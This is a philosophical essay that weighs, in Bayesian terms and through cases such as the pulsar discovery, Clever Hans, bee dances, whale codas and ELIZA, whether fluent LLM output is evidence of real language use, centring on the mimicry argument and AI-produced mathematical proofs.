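In the summer of 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed some "scruff" on the paper charts from a new radio telescope. Members of her group jokingly named its source after little green men. In late November a faster recorder showed that the scruff was a series of pulses about 1⅓ seconds apart, and by December some senior members were seriously considering that aliens might have sent them. The group was dealing with an unknown signaller, one whose nature, origin and history the observer does not know.

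Bell Burnell (1979), in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, recalls that her research group first looked for a human cause of the signals. The source reappeared every 23 hours 56 minutes, as the stars do, so it was not on Earth unless other astronomers were producing it. The group also ruled out radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large metal building beside the telescope. Colleagues then detected the pulses with a second telescope, which ruled out a fault in the first.

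Once human senders had been ruled out, an alien one looked more likely. In *Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source*, Hewish, Bell and colleagues (1968) calculated that the source was at most 4,800 km across, much smaller than the Earth, and that its period varied by less than one part in ten million. At any instant the signal occupied only a narrow band of frequencies, which swept downwards as some military radars do. *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) reports that Antony Hewish, Bell's supervisor, mentioned the pulses to the geophysicist Edward Bullard, who told him that narrow-band signals probably came from intelligent beings.

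The case for a sender then weakened quickly. Peter Scheuer, another member of the group, pointed out that the thin gas between the stars delays low radio frequencies more than high ones, so it would turn an ordinary pulse spanning many frequencies into the same kind of downward sweep. Hewish checked whether the pulses came from a planet. Pulses from a planet orbiting a star should reach us slightly closer together as it approaches and further apart as it recedes, but the only such effect he found came from the Earth's own orbit. On 21 December Bell found a second source in a different part of the sky, with pulses 1.2 seconds apart. She thought it very unlikely that two lots of little green men would choose the same improbable frequency and the same time to signal to the same planet.

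The group dropped the idea of a sender in early January, about a week before Hewish thought the source might be a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star. Astronomers later worked out that these stars spin and sweep a beam of radio waves past the Earth. So the group had good reason to reject a sender before it knew what the source was.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence E should change the odds on a hypothesis H. In its odds form it reads:

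P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The odds that a hypothesis is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant, even if it is striking.

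In the table, H means that a civilisation was sending the pulses, and not-H means that their source was natural. All the numbers are invented. The starting odds are 1 to 1,000.

| Evidence | Probability if a civilisation is sending | Probability if the source is natural | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, regular pulses | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 | 1 to 10 |
| Narrow, sweeping band, before Scheuer's explanation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
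| The same band, after Scheuer's explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (replaces 10) | 1 to 10 |
| No sign of an orbiting planet | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1 to 80 |
| A similar source elsewhere in the sky | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1/50 | 1 to 4,000 |

Scheuer's explanation lowered the sweeping band's likelihood ratio by showing astronomers that a natural source would produce the band too. The band looked the same on the charts as before. The last row depends on Bell's assumption that two sources would mean two separate civilisations. If one civilisation had set up many beacons, a second source would be no surprise, and finding it would hardly lower the odds.

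The pulses would not have been language even if they had been proven to come from a sender. Once a listener knows the period, she can predict each new pulse and learns nothing more from it. Pattern in general is a poor sign of language, as an experiment in *An Exploratory Framework for Future SETI Applications* (Yu, 2025) unintentionally shows. Yu converted 12-second sound clips into symbols, fed them to the small version of GPT-2, and scored how orderly its output was. Whale and bird sounds scored well above white noise, but human speech scored only slightly above it. Yu suggests using the score to pick out signals that deserve a closer look, but a search that relied on it might miss a broadcast in English.

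### A horse that watched its questioner

In 1904 crowds in Berlin were watching a horse called Clever Hans answer questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him and sincerely believed that he could read and do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged tests in which the questioner didn't know the answer, and alternated them with ordinary ones. For the sums, two people each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that nobody else could know the total. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, gives these results:

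| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly couldn't. Pfungst eventually noticed that Hans was watching the questioner's movements. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and when the taps reached the right number they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly. Pfungst could get whatever answer he wanted by making these movements deliberately.

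When the questioner knew the total, a horse that could add and a horse that watched the questioner's head would both get about 29 sums out of 31 right. The likelihood ratio of those successes is therefore close to 1, and a thousand more would not have supported von Osten's claim that his horse could add. The horse's score of 3 out of 31 when the questioner didn't know the total settled the question, because only a horse that couldn't add would do so badly.

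An LLM can also rely on shallow cues. Zewe (2025) reports in MIT News on a study which found that models sometimes link a sentence pattern with a topic. After learning from questions such as "Where is Paris located?", a model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but makes no sense. A correct answer to the real question is therefore weak evidence of understanding, because the model could have produced it from the pattern and the word "Paris" alone. Like Pfungst, a tester can distinguish understanding from reliance on a cue by keeping the cue and removing the content, or by keeping the content and changing the cue.

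### Bees and whales

Some signals look more impressive after investigation. A honeybee that has found food runs in a straight line across the comb while waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. In the 1940s the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out that the angle between the run and vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. The run also lasts longer when the food is further away, by very roughly one second per kilometre. An interpreter could write something close to a T-sentence for such a run: a one-second run 40 degrees to the right of vertical is correct if and only if there is food about a kilometre away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

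Other bees use this information. In 2005 Riley and colleagues caught bees that had followed a dance, released them somewhere else and tracked them by radar. The bees flew in roughly the direction and distance that would have taken them from the hive to the food, so they arrived at the wrong spot.

The dance therefore has content and can be wrong, yet few researchers call it a language. Bees use it only to indicate places worth visiting, such as food sources and nest sites, and cannot use it to ask a question or deny anything. When von Frisch put food high on a radio mast above a hive, the dancers could not indicate height, and the bees they sent out searched the ground. A signal can carry exact information about the world without having the range needed to express the connected beliefs that Davidson describes.

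Nobody knows what most sperm whale signals convey. The whales exchange codas, short series of clicks that they probably learn from one another. Clans use different codas, which signal membership. Simms (2026), in *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world'*, reports that the Mediterranean population may be splitting into two groups with their own dialects. Gašper Beguš, the linguist who tested LLMs on the pronunciation rules of invented words, also studies these whales. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, sorted 1,214 codas into two kinds, which they call a-codas and i-codas. Below 10,000 hertz, a-codas have one strong resonance, at about 5,780 hertz, while i-codas have two, at about 3,757 and 6,579 hertz. The clicks within a coda are nearly always of one kind, which suggests to them that the whales control the difference. They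 compare the two kinds to vowels but say that nobody has yet shown that codas refer to anything.

Marine biologists criticised the comparison in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. Luke Rendell called it "completely nonsense", arguing that recording can add ripples that look like the reported pattern and that there is no evidence that whales respond to the pattern. Stephanie King suspected that the pattern reflects how alert a whale is. Denise Herzing, who studies dolphins, objected to the word "vowel" because exaggerated claims in the 1960s and 1970s had held back research in her field. Beguš replied that his team had found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings, made with different equipment.

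A follow-up study, *The Phonology Of Sperm Whale Coda Vowels* (2026), found that i-codas come in distinct short and long versions and that the proportions of a- and i-codas depend on the rhythm. These findings make it less likely that the vowels are an accident of recording, but Beguš still told Scientific American that he did not know for certain whether they carry meaning (*Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*).

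The whales' exchanges may not be much like conversation either. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, reanalysed recordings of whales that another team had described as both taking turns and overlapping. One whale's coda began within two seconds after the end of another's in 13.6% of neighbouring pairs. When Cordivari shuffled the gaps between each whale's own codas, which destroyed any coordination between whales, the figure rose to 23.4%. But codas overlapped in 25.4% of pairs, compared with about 16% in two kinds of artificially altered recordings. The whales seem to coordinate, but more like singers in a chorus than people in a conversation. These figures assume that the whales were within about 750 metres of each other on average, because sound takes time to travel between them.

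*Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Caribbean whales near ships shorten the gaps between clicks and use one pattern more than another. This change could be a message about the ship or just an effect of noise and stress. A better test would be to play whales two codas that differ only in their "vowel" and see whether they react differently.

Whales have the kind of past that Davidson required, with long experience of calves, squid and ships, but we can't interpret their signals. We can read an LLM's sentences immediately, but its past gives us reason to doubt whether it understands them.

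### Reading ELIZA's script

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, published its method in 1966. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords and rearranged the words around them. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", kept the word between them and replied "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no keyword, it could produce a stock phrase such as "Please go on". It could also return to an earlier remark that began with "my", which made it seem as if it had been thinking about the user's life.

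Weizenbaum expected that explaining a program in this way would make its magic crumble, and it does for anyone who understands the script. The rule for "you" and "me" works equally well with a meaningless verb, as in "It seems that you glorp me". Once a reader knows the rule, the apt reply is no more probable if ELIZA understands hatred than if it doesn't.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) respond to Cappelen and Dever's argument that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with LLMs. They say a better performance might simply produce a stronger illusion. They are right that a lasting impression proves little. But people stopped crediting ELIZA with understanding because they could read an explanation of every reply, and nobody has such an explanation for an LLM.

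### The training goal and the trained network

We know that engineers trained LLMs to predict text written by people. This supports the mimicry explanation, that a system produces language-like output because its makers shaped it to resemble the output of language users. Even if such a system understands nothing, its fluent English is much less surprising than fluent English from a source that had never encountered any. As with the sweeping band in 1967, knowing the cause brings the likelihood ratio of fluency down towards 1.

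We cannot infer what a network computes just from knowing what it was trained to do. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Similarly, knowing that a student studied only to pass an exam does not show whether they learned the subject or just memorised past exam papers.

Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, imagines archaeologists with clay tablets in an unknown script. Someone produces an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of every tablet from the left, but we still want to know what the symbols mean. Barenholtz thinks an LLM is like this algorithm, because it represents each word only by its relations to other words. But suppose the left sides list deliveries of grain and the right sides give the totals. An algorithm that succeeds on new tablets would probably have to add, although its designer asked only for predictions.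 We could discover that it adds by examining it, but not that the numbers counted grain rather than sheep.

*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) shows how much a model can extract from relations between words. The researchers replaced most or all of the content words in texts with nonsense and asked LLMs what the texts said. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Nothing in that sentence alone indicates a chair, so the model must have used the rest of the passage or remembered the original. If it used the passage, the same sensitivity to sentence patterns that makes a model answer "France" to a nonsense question also helped it work out what the altered text meant. Saying that a model only matches patterns is therefore not a reason to deny that it understands, unless one also specifies which patterns it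 matches and what it does with them.

### Looking inside

Researchers can now examine some of this directly. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal steps using features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same features for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages, along with others specific to each language.

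The researchers also changed the features to see whether they affected the model's output. When they suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, the model produced a word for "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it produced a word for "cold". So the model was using something like a concept shared across languages, rather than three separate sets of memorised word pairs.

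The same study is relevant to speaker meaning. The model had to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active before it began the new line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Choosing a word in advance and fitting the earlier words to it is at least part of what having an intention involves, but it does not amount to intending to affect a reader's state of mind.

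These methods have serious limits. The second network only approximates the model, researchers name its features by looking at the texts that activate them, and the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Freire and colleagues warn more generally that finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Li and colleagues addressed this concern in a small model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a record of the board inside the model, altered it, and saw the predicted moves change to match. Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama 2 models contain something like a map of where places are, but the models may seldom use it.

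Studies of a model's internals do not rule out the shifted reading, on which a chatbot's "Paris" refers to Rome, because that reading changes what the words refer to without changing any feature or connection in the network. Davidson made a similar point about programs. Findings about internals are therefore better evidence of how a model connects its concepts than of whether those concepts refer to anything outside the text.

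### When a mechanism explains understanding away

People often treat any explanation of how an LLM works as proof that it doesn't understand, but human brains work by some mechanism too.

A mechanism explains understanding away if it accounts for the system's behaviour, including in new situations, and no part of it performs the functions of understanding. These functions include keeping track of what the conversation is about, drawing conclusions, and using them to decide what to say. If some part of the mechanism performs these functions, the explanation describes how the system understands.

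Hans's habit of watching the questioner's head explains away his apparent arithmetic, because it accounts for both his successes and his failures, and the questioner did the sums. ELIZA's script explains away its apparent sympathy, because nothing in the program keeps track of who hates whom. Next-token prediction doesn't explain away an LLM's abilities, because it doesn't account for them. GPT-2, which wrote nonsense about the meaning of life, and Claude Opus 4.8, which would have come fourth in the linguistics olympiad, both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why Claude did so much better.

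Whether a model reasons may vary from one answer to the next, and a single answer can combine a shortcut with a real intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues asked their model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have answered without reasoning if it had simply learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". They found some direct influence of this kind, but they also found that features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

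People can accept the test and still disagree about what understanding involves. A follower of Searle will say that no amount of keeping track is enough, while a follower of Davidson will ask whether the Texas features come in any part from dealings with Texas, and will have to check the training records to find out.

### Seeing minds in text

The opposite mistake is to assume that fluent text reveals a mind. People see minds on much weaker evidence than fluent text. In a 1944 experiment, viewers of a film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, fear and escape. Freire and colleagues review a theory that evolution made us quick to detect agents because mistaking a rustling bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator may be fatal. A detector this sensitive produces many false alarms, so the feeling that someone is there has a low likelihood ratio.

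Freire and colleagues propose the name "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text that doesn't provide enough evidence of one. Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in clouds and electrical sockets. They stress that people may still have this impression when they know they are talking to a computer, and that some attributions of mind to AI systems may be correct. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has written about "semantic pareidolia" in similar terms and, according to a summary by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, calls on society to develop "cultural antibodies" to it.

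The comparison with clouds is imperfect, because an LLM's sentences resemble human writing as a result of training on text by millions of people, whereas no face helped to shape the cloud. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes a better comparison, with a mirror. The face in a mirror is real, and the mistake is to think it is behind the glass. The essay points out that text can describe an inner life in any amount of detail without settling whether one exists. We should expect an LLM trained on diaries and novels to produce moving descriptions of loneliness whether or not it has ever been lonely.

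A model's descriptions of its own thinking need the same caution. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. But inside the network, one set of features had estimated the approximate total while another had worked out its last digit.

Experimenters can test such reports if they have another way of knowing the right answer. In a later study from 2025, Lindsey inserted the pattern of activity for a chosen concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, it noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. A correct report read much like any other chatbot's talk about its thoughts, but it counted as evidence because Lindsey had chosen the concept and the prompt gave no hint of it.

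## How a language model differs from an unknown source of signals

It can seem unfair to doubt that LLMs use language if we would not doubt it of aliens who talked in the same way. This complaint rests on an argument from parity:

1. If an unknown signaller answered us as LLMs do, we would call it a language user.
2. LLMs do answer us in that way.
3. If two signallers behave alike, we should reach the same verdict on both.
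4. So we should call LLMs language users.

Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism’s Revenge*, tells a similar story about consciousness. People meet aliens who have science, art and friendships, and some people fall in love with them. Years later, scientists discover that the aliens' brains are so unlike ours that, according to the best theories, the aliens have no conscious experience. Shevlin asks whether we should then trust the theories or the behaviour. He adds that LLMs differ from the aliens because LLMs' behaviour is "causally derivative on our own".

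LLMs answer much as a language user would, at least in typed conversation. Their remaining oddities matter little, because aliens would probably make strange mistakes in English too. Schwitzgebel (2025) points out in *AI Mimics and AI Children* that we would not deny consciousness to an alien for being clumsy or near-sighted.

If a radio source near another star began answering our broadcasts in sensible English, we would be right to conclude that a language user was responsible. But that user might not have composed the replies, because the aliens might have left that job to a machine like an LLM. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations* proposes that we do this ourselves, by transmitting an LLM as a richer message than music or mathematics. Aliens who questioned it would learn that someone used language, but would not yet know whether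 the model did.

We are in much the same position with LLMs on Earth, except that we already know who that somebody is. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's blog post *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024) makes this point about consciousness. Certain behaviour may show that a conscious being is responsible for it, but when a mimic produces the behaviour, the conscious being responsible is the one the mimic resembles.

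The parity argument fails at the third step. Two signallers can behave alike even though we know different things about where their behaviour came from, and this knowledge affects what the behaviour is evidence of. The argument does succeed under Rorty's criterion, by which all that matters is whether pairing a system's words with ours helps us predict it, because behaviour then decides the question.

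### Four differences

If a distant source used its own language, we would have to discover how its signals pair with our sentences, and almost every pairing we tried would produce nonsense. A pairing that kept working for hundreds of new messages would therefore be strong evidence that the signals were language. An LLM's sentences make sense as English from the start because engineers trained it on English, so we have no pairing to discover. This makes its fluency weaker evidence that it means anything.

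On reference, however, the same difference counts in the LLM's favour. The people who wrote its training text used "Paris" to refer to Paris, whereas we would at first know of no connection between an alien word and anything else. A distant source that replied in English would fall in between. It must have learned English from our broadcasts, but it might have learned only to copy them.

Engineers also shaped the LLM's output to resemble human text, which is a reason not to take it at face value. By contrast, beings on a distant planet probably had no reason to build a machine that resembles us.

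A distant sender must also have purposes and a world of its own. Somebody had to find metal, generate power, build the transmitter and want to use it. Before we understood any message, we would know that the transmitter's builders had long interacted with objects and with one another, as Davidson required. We can infer from an LLM's existence only that its engineers had done so. By Davidson's criterion, this counts heavily against a text-only model but less against a software agent, which itself interacts with files and programs.

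Finally, we can question, copy, alter and inspect an LLM. If an alien sender were 50 light years away, one question and its answer would take a century. A tester can put a thousand questions to an LLM in an afternoon, restart a conversation many times from the same point, change a feature inside the network to see what depends on it, and, if the makers allow it, check whether an answer appears in the training text. This access doesn't favour either verdict, but judging an LLM only on the kind of evidence we would have about an alien would ignore most of the evidence available.

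### Schwitzgebel and Pober on aliens and mimics

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, also argue that we should treat aliens and machines differently, in their case when judging whether they are conscious, meaning whether they have subjective experience. Since no theory of consciousness has general support, they ask what we should assume until one does.

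Schwitzgebel and Pober call a creature behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, with these words referring only to patterns of behaviour. They assume that such creatures evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If humans were the only conscious ones, we would be inexplicably lucky. Astronomers since Copernicus have learned to distrust the idea that we occupy a special place, such as the centre of the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober recommend the same distrust about consciousness, unless we find evidence that we are special.

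This still allows that, say, a tenth of these species are conscious, since we wouldn't need much luck to be among them. They reply that we should expect a striking difference between the conscious species and the rest. Until we find one in a particular species, we should assume that it is conscious.

One worry is that this reasoning proves too much. Lumps of coal contain carbon, as we do, but are not conscious, so we are special among things that contain carbon. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we already have good evidence about coal, and that the reasoning applies only to groups about which we have no independent evidence, such as behaviourally sophisticated aliens.

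Mimics differ from an unknown source of signals. Predators avoid toxic monarch butterflies and the viceroy butterflies that look like them. The viceroy has its wing pattern because of how predators react to the monarch's. Schwitzgebel and Pober find the same relationship in a talking toy and in an LLM.

| | Butterfly | Talking toy | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it resembles | The monarch | English speakers | People who wrote the training text |
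| What observers notice | A wing pattern | The sound "hello" | "The capital of California is Sacramento" |
| What this normally indicates in the original | Toxicity | An intention to greet | Knowledge that Sacramento is the capital |
| Whose reaction explains the resemblance | Predators | Children | Users |

In each case, we can explain the feature observers notice without supposing that the mimic has what that feature normally indicates. So we can't infer toxicity from the viceroy's wings, or an intention to greet from the toy's "hello". A mimic might still have what the feature normally indicates, and viceroys might be toxic to some predators. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude only that we would need some other reason to think so.

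Schwitzgebel and Pober apply their argument to LLMs by considering what pretraining rewards. If a model had only this training, its answers would change if people had written different texts about the same world, but not if the world were different and the texts were the same. In posttraining, however, engineers can also reward a model for being right or for achieving a goal. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that mimicry is still the main reason current models write as we do, but that their argument would not apply to a model trained mainly by succeeding or failing in the world.

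Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore reject parity between aliens and robots. In their 2024 draft of the paper, they use Turing's test to illustrate the principle they oppose. On that principle, anyone who would give the test to one should give it to the other and draw similar conclusions from similar results. Their objection concerns what we have reason to believe. They accept that if an alien and a robot were the same in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would.

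Schwitzgebel's essay uses the example of a naturally evolved mimic to show that being artificial is not the issue. Suppose we receive a signal from a nearby star and know that it is a mash-up of our own broadcasts. Perhaps mats of jelly in an alien ocean protect themselves by recombining their predators' radio signals, and have now done this with ours. The jelly might be conscious, but if it transmitted "take me to your leader", we could not infer that it wanted to meet our leader.

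### From consciousness to language

The mimicry argument applies almost unchanged to language. An intention to greet is a simple case of speaker meaning, and the example about Sacramento concerns what a speaker knows. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) states explicitly that we cannot infer either consciousness or linguistic understanding from a mimic's text without further argument.

The conclusion of the Copernican argument should instead be that we are not the only creatures in the universe who mean something by their signals. This is at least as plausible as the original conclusion. If members of a species build spacecraft together by exchanging flexible signals, they almost certainly respond to the same objects and to one another's responses. That would give them the triangulation and the history that Davidson required, whether or not they are conscious. But to make this argument,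 we need to know a lot about how the species lives. Bees also communicate and cooperate, but their dance lacks the range of a human language.

Schwitzgebel and Pober doubt that anyone could soon produce a convincing further argument that a mimic is conscious, because the science of consciousness is so unsettled. For language, however, testers already know some of what to look for, such as whether a model keeps using a new word or adjusts its descriptions when a partner misunderstands. The mimicry argument is therefore less likely to leave the question about language unresolved.

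Schwitzgebel and Pober use history only as evidence, and they take no side on whether Swampman, the accidental duplicate of Davidson, would have a mind. Davidson thought that a speaker's history partly determines whether it means anything by its words. An LLM's history makes its fluency weak evidence, and if Davidson was right, that history may also prevent the LLM from meaning anything.

### The same reply from two sources

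Suppose we ask a question and get a fluent, sensible reply in English, once from a transmitter in space and once from an LLM. The hypothesis is that whatever composed the reply means something by it. The numbers below are invented, and both columns start from odds of 1 to 1,000.

| | Transmitter in space | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reply if the source means something | 0.05 | 0.99 |
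| Share of sources that mean nothing but mimic us | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Probability of the reply from such a mimic | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Probability of the reply if the source means nothing | 0.000005 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10,000 | 1.02 |
| Odds after the reply | 10 to 1 | 1 to 980 |

The second row gives the share of mimics among sources that mean nothing. In space, nearly all such sources are stars, gas clouds and other natural objects, which would almost never answer a question in English. The fourth row is the share of mimics multiplied by their chance of replying, and the likelihood ratio is the first row divided by the fourth.

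A language user in space is quite unlikely to send the reply, since it may not know English or may not want to answer. The reply is still strong evidence of a language user because almost nothing else would send it. An LLM would almost certainly reply well whether or not it meant anything, so the likelihood ratio for its reply is about 1, and the reply is little evidence of meaning. The ratio for the transmission from space would also fall to about 1 if we learned that it came from Schwitzgebel's jelly.

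Collecting a thousand fluent replies doesn't make the LLM's ratio large. Once a model has written one fluent answer, we expect more of them under either hypothesis, so the later ones barely change the ratio. Multiplying 1.02 by itself a thousand times would be correct only if the replies were independent.

A ratio near 1 is not evidence against the LLM either, so someone who started at even odds should stay close to even odds.

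In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro imagines one of our LLMs arriving as a black box on an extraterrestrial probe. Its behaviour and internal workings are unchanged, but nobody knows how it came to exist. He expects many readers to think it more likely to be intelligent than the LLM we have. They would be reasoning correctly from less information, because they would not know that the box was a mimic. Gilestro agrees that a system's origins are real evidence, and asks how much weight that evidence should keep as other evidence accumulates.

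His answer is a Bayesian version of Turing's game. Turing's interrogator considers only behaviour. Gilestro's judge considers behaviour (B) together with evidence about mechanism (M), which includes the system's design, its training and what researchers find inside it. The probability that the system is intelligent (I) then follows this rule:

P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) × P(I)

Gilestro multiplies how well intelligence predicts the behaviour by a starting probability based on the mechanism. He wants to stop people from ignoring the mechanism when they are impressed and bringing it up only when they want to deny intelligence. This is a good rule, but mechanism affects more than the starting probability. Gilestro's result is only proportional (∝) to the probability of intelligence, and turning it into a probability requires a comparison with how well the absence of intelligence predicts the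 same evidence. Knowing that engineers trained a system on human text makes fluent writing more likely in the absence of intelligence. The mimicry argument is mainly about this likelihood, which Gilestro's formula doesn't show.

### Critics of the mimicry argument

Gilestro mainly objects that some sceptics would dismiss any performance as mimicry. He compares their reasoning to that of people who doubted Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. Printers refused to publish her poems in 1772 because they did not believe she could have written them. A committee of eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, without naming any technical fault in the poems. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no equivalent in debates about LLMs.

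He says that to avoid the trap, a sceptic must, before seeing the results, name a test that someone could run and agree to accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. Schwitzgebel and Pober largely avoid this criticism, because they say which kind of training would make their argument no longer apply, and they accept that a mimic could turn out to have the hidden feature. *AI and Consciousness* gives AlphaGo as an example of an AI system that is not a mimic. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict human experts' moves, but it then improved by playing against itself, and this later training rewarded winning instead of resemblance to human players.

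*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) raises the related objection that the usual grounds for denying consciousness to a perfect mimic cannot be discovered by interacting with it or observing it. This is a fair criticism of Searle, who never said how to detect the causal powers he thought computers lacked. It does not affect the mimicry argument, because people can check the records of a model's training.

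Gilestro also argues against the simplest account of copying, that an LLM stores its training text word for word. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much, so the model can't have kept all of it. He notes that this doesn't prove understanding, since file-compression programs also save space without understanding anything.

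Another objection is that children also learn to talk by imitation. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply with the example of a child who repeats the invented word "blicket" after an adult says it in front of a blicket. The child imitates the sound, but she says it because she understands that the word goes with the object. They say the same of Alex, a grey parrot who used his talent for mimicry to produce a real signal when he said "four corner paper" on seeing square pieces of paper.

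The reply about children works for words that a child learns in the presence of the things they describe, but people learn much of what they know from others. A schoolgirl who says that Sacramento is the capital of California has probably read or heard it. If her books had named another city, she would have too, even if the world were the same. In this respect she is like the LLM. So for second-hand knowledge, the reply also needs Davidson's condition that a speaker's basic words connect directly with the world. The schoolgirl meets this condition with words such as "road", but a text-only model does not meet it.

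Dan Pallies, commenting on Schwitzgebel's first version of the argument, *The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), thought that Copernican reasoning should apply to mimics as well, because if sophisticated mimics were much less likely to be conscious, we would be privileged among sophisticated creatures. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that mimics may be too rare in the universe to matter, or that the principle should cover only non-mimics. Excluding mimics is reasonable, because we have a specific reason to doubt that their behaviour indicates consciousness and no such reason for aliens in general.

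The most promising objection is that good enough mimicry may produce the real thing. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias, commenting on the later blog post, said that a butterfly that evolved to copy the monarch's poison as well as its appearance would be poisonous. Another commenter said that a program that mimics a world-class chess player is a chess player. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept the general point. They say that if an animal has to behave for millions of years as though it had a long-term memory, the obvious method is to have one. How far this supports the case that LLMs use language depends on which parts of using language a system can fake.

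### Proofs that nobody had written

Schwitzgebel's first version of the argument covers sentences that do not appear in the training text. An LLM that writes a new summary of *Hamlet* still follows the patterns of human summaries, so mimicry can explain it. Valid proofs are harder to explain as mimicry, because a proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, however convincing it looks. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that mimicry requires a gap between the feature observers notice and what that feature indicates. If you hold up three fingers and someone copies you, that person is also holding up three fingers. Likewise, a system that copies the form of a proof and produces a valid one has produced an actual proof.

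On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its models. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which has a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is intractably hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career trying to prove it, found that the proof used a "completely new bizarre code", or way of encoding information. She called it "alien craziness" and still thought there might be a more natural proof. Many of her colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true, so the model could not have got the answer by repeating what experts agreed on.

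Another result contradicted what many experts believed. The usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and researchers have since tried to find the smallest possible exponent. In October, OpenAI's models found a method with exponent 9/4, and on 24 November they proved that no method has a smaller one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the answer was 2, so a system that only imitated them would have given that answer too.

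The evidence against copying comes from more than one company's models. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. The conjecture states that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant, a similar quantity. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the two proofs give different minimum sizes for the calculation, so neither simply repeats the other.

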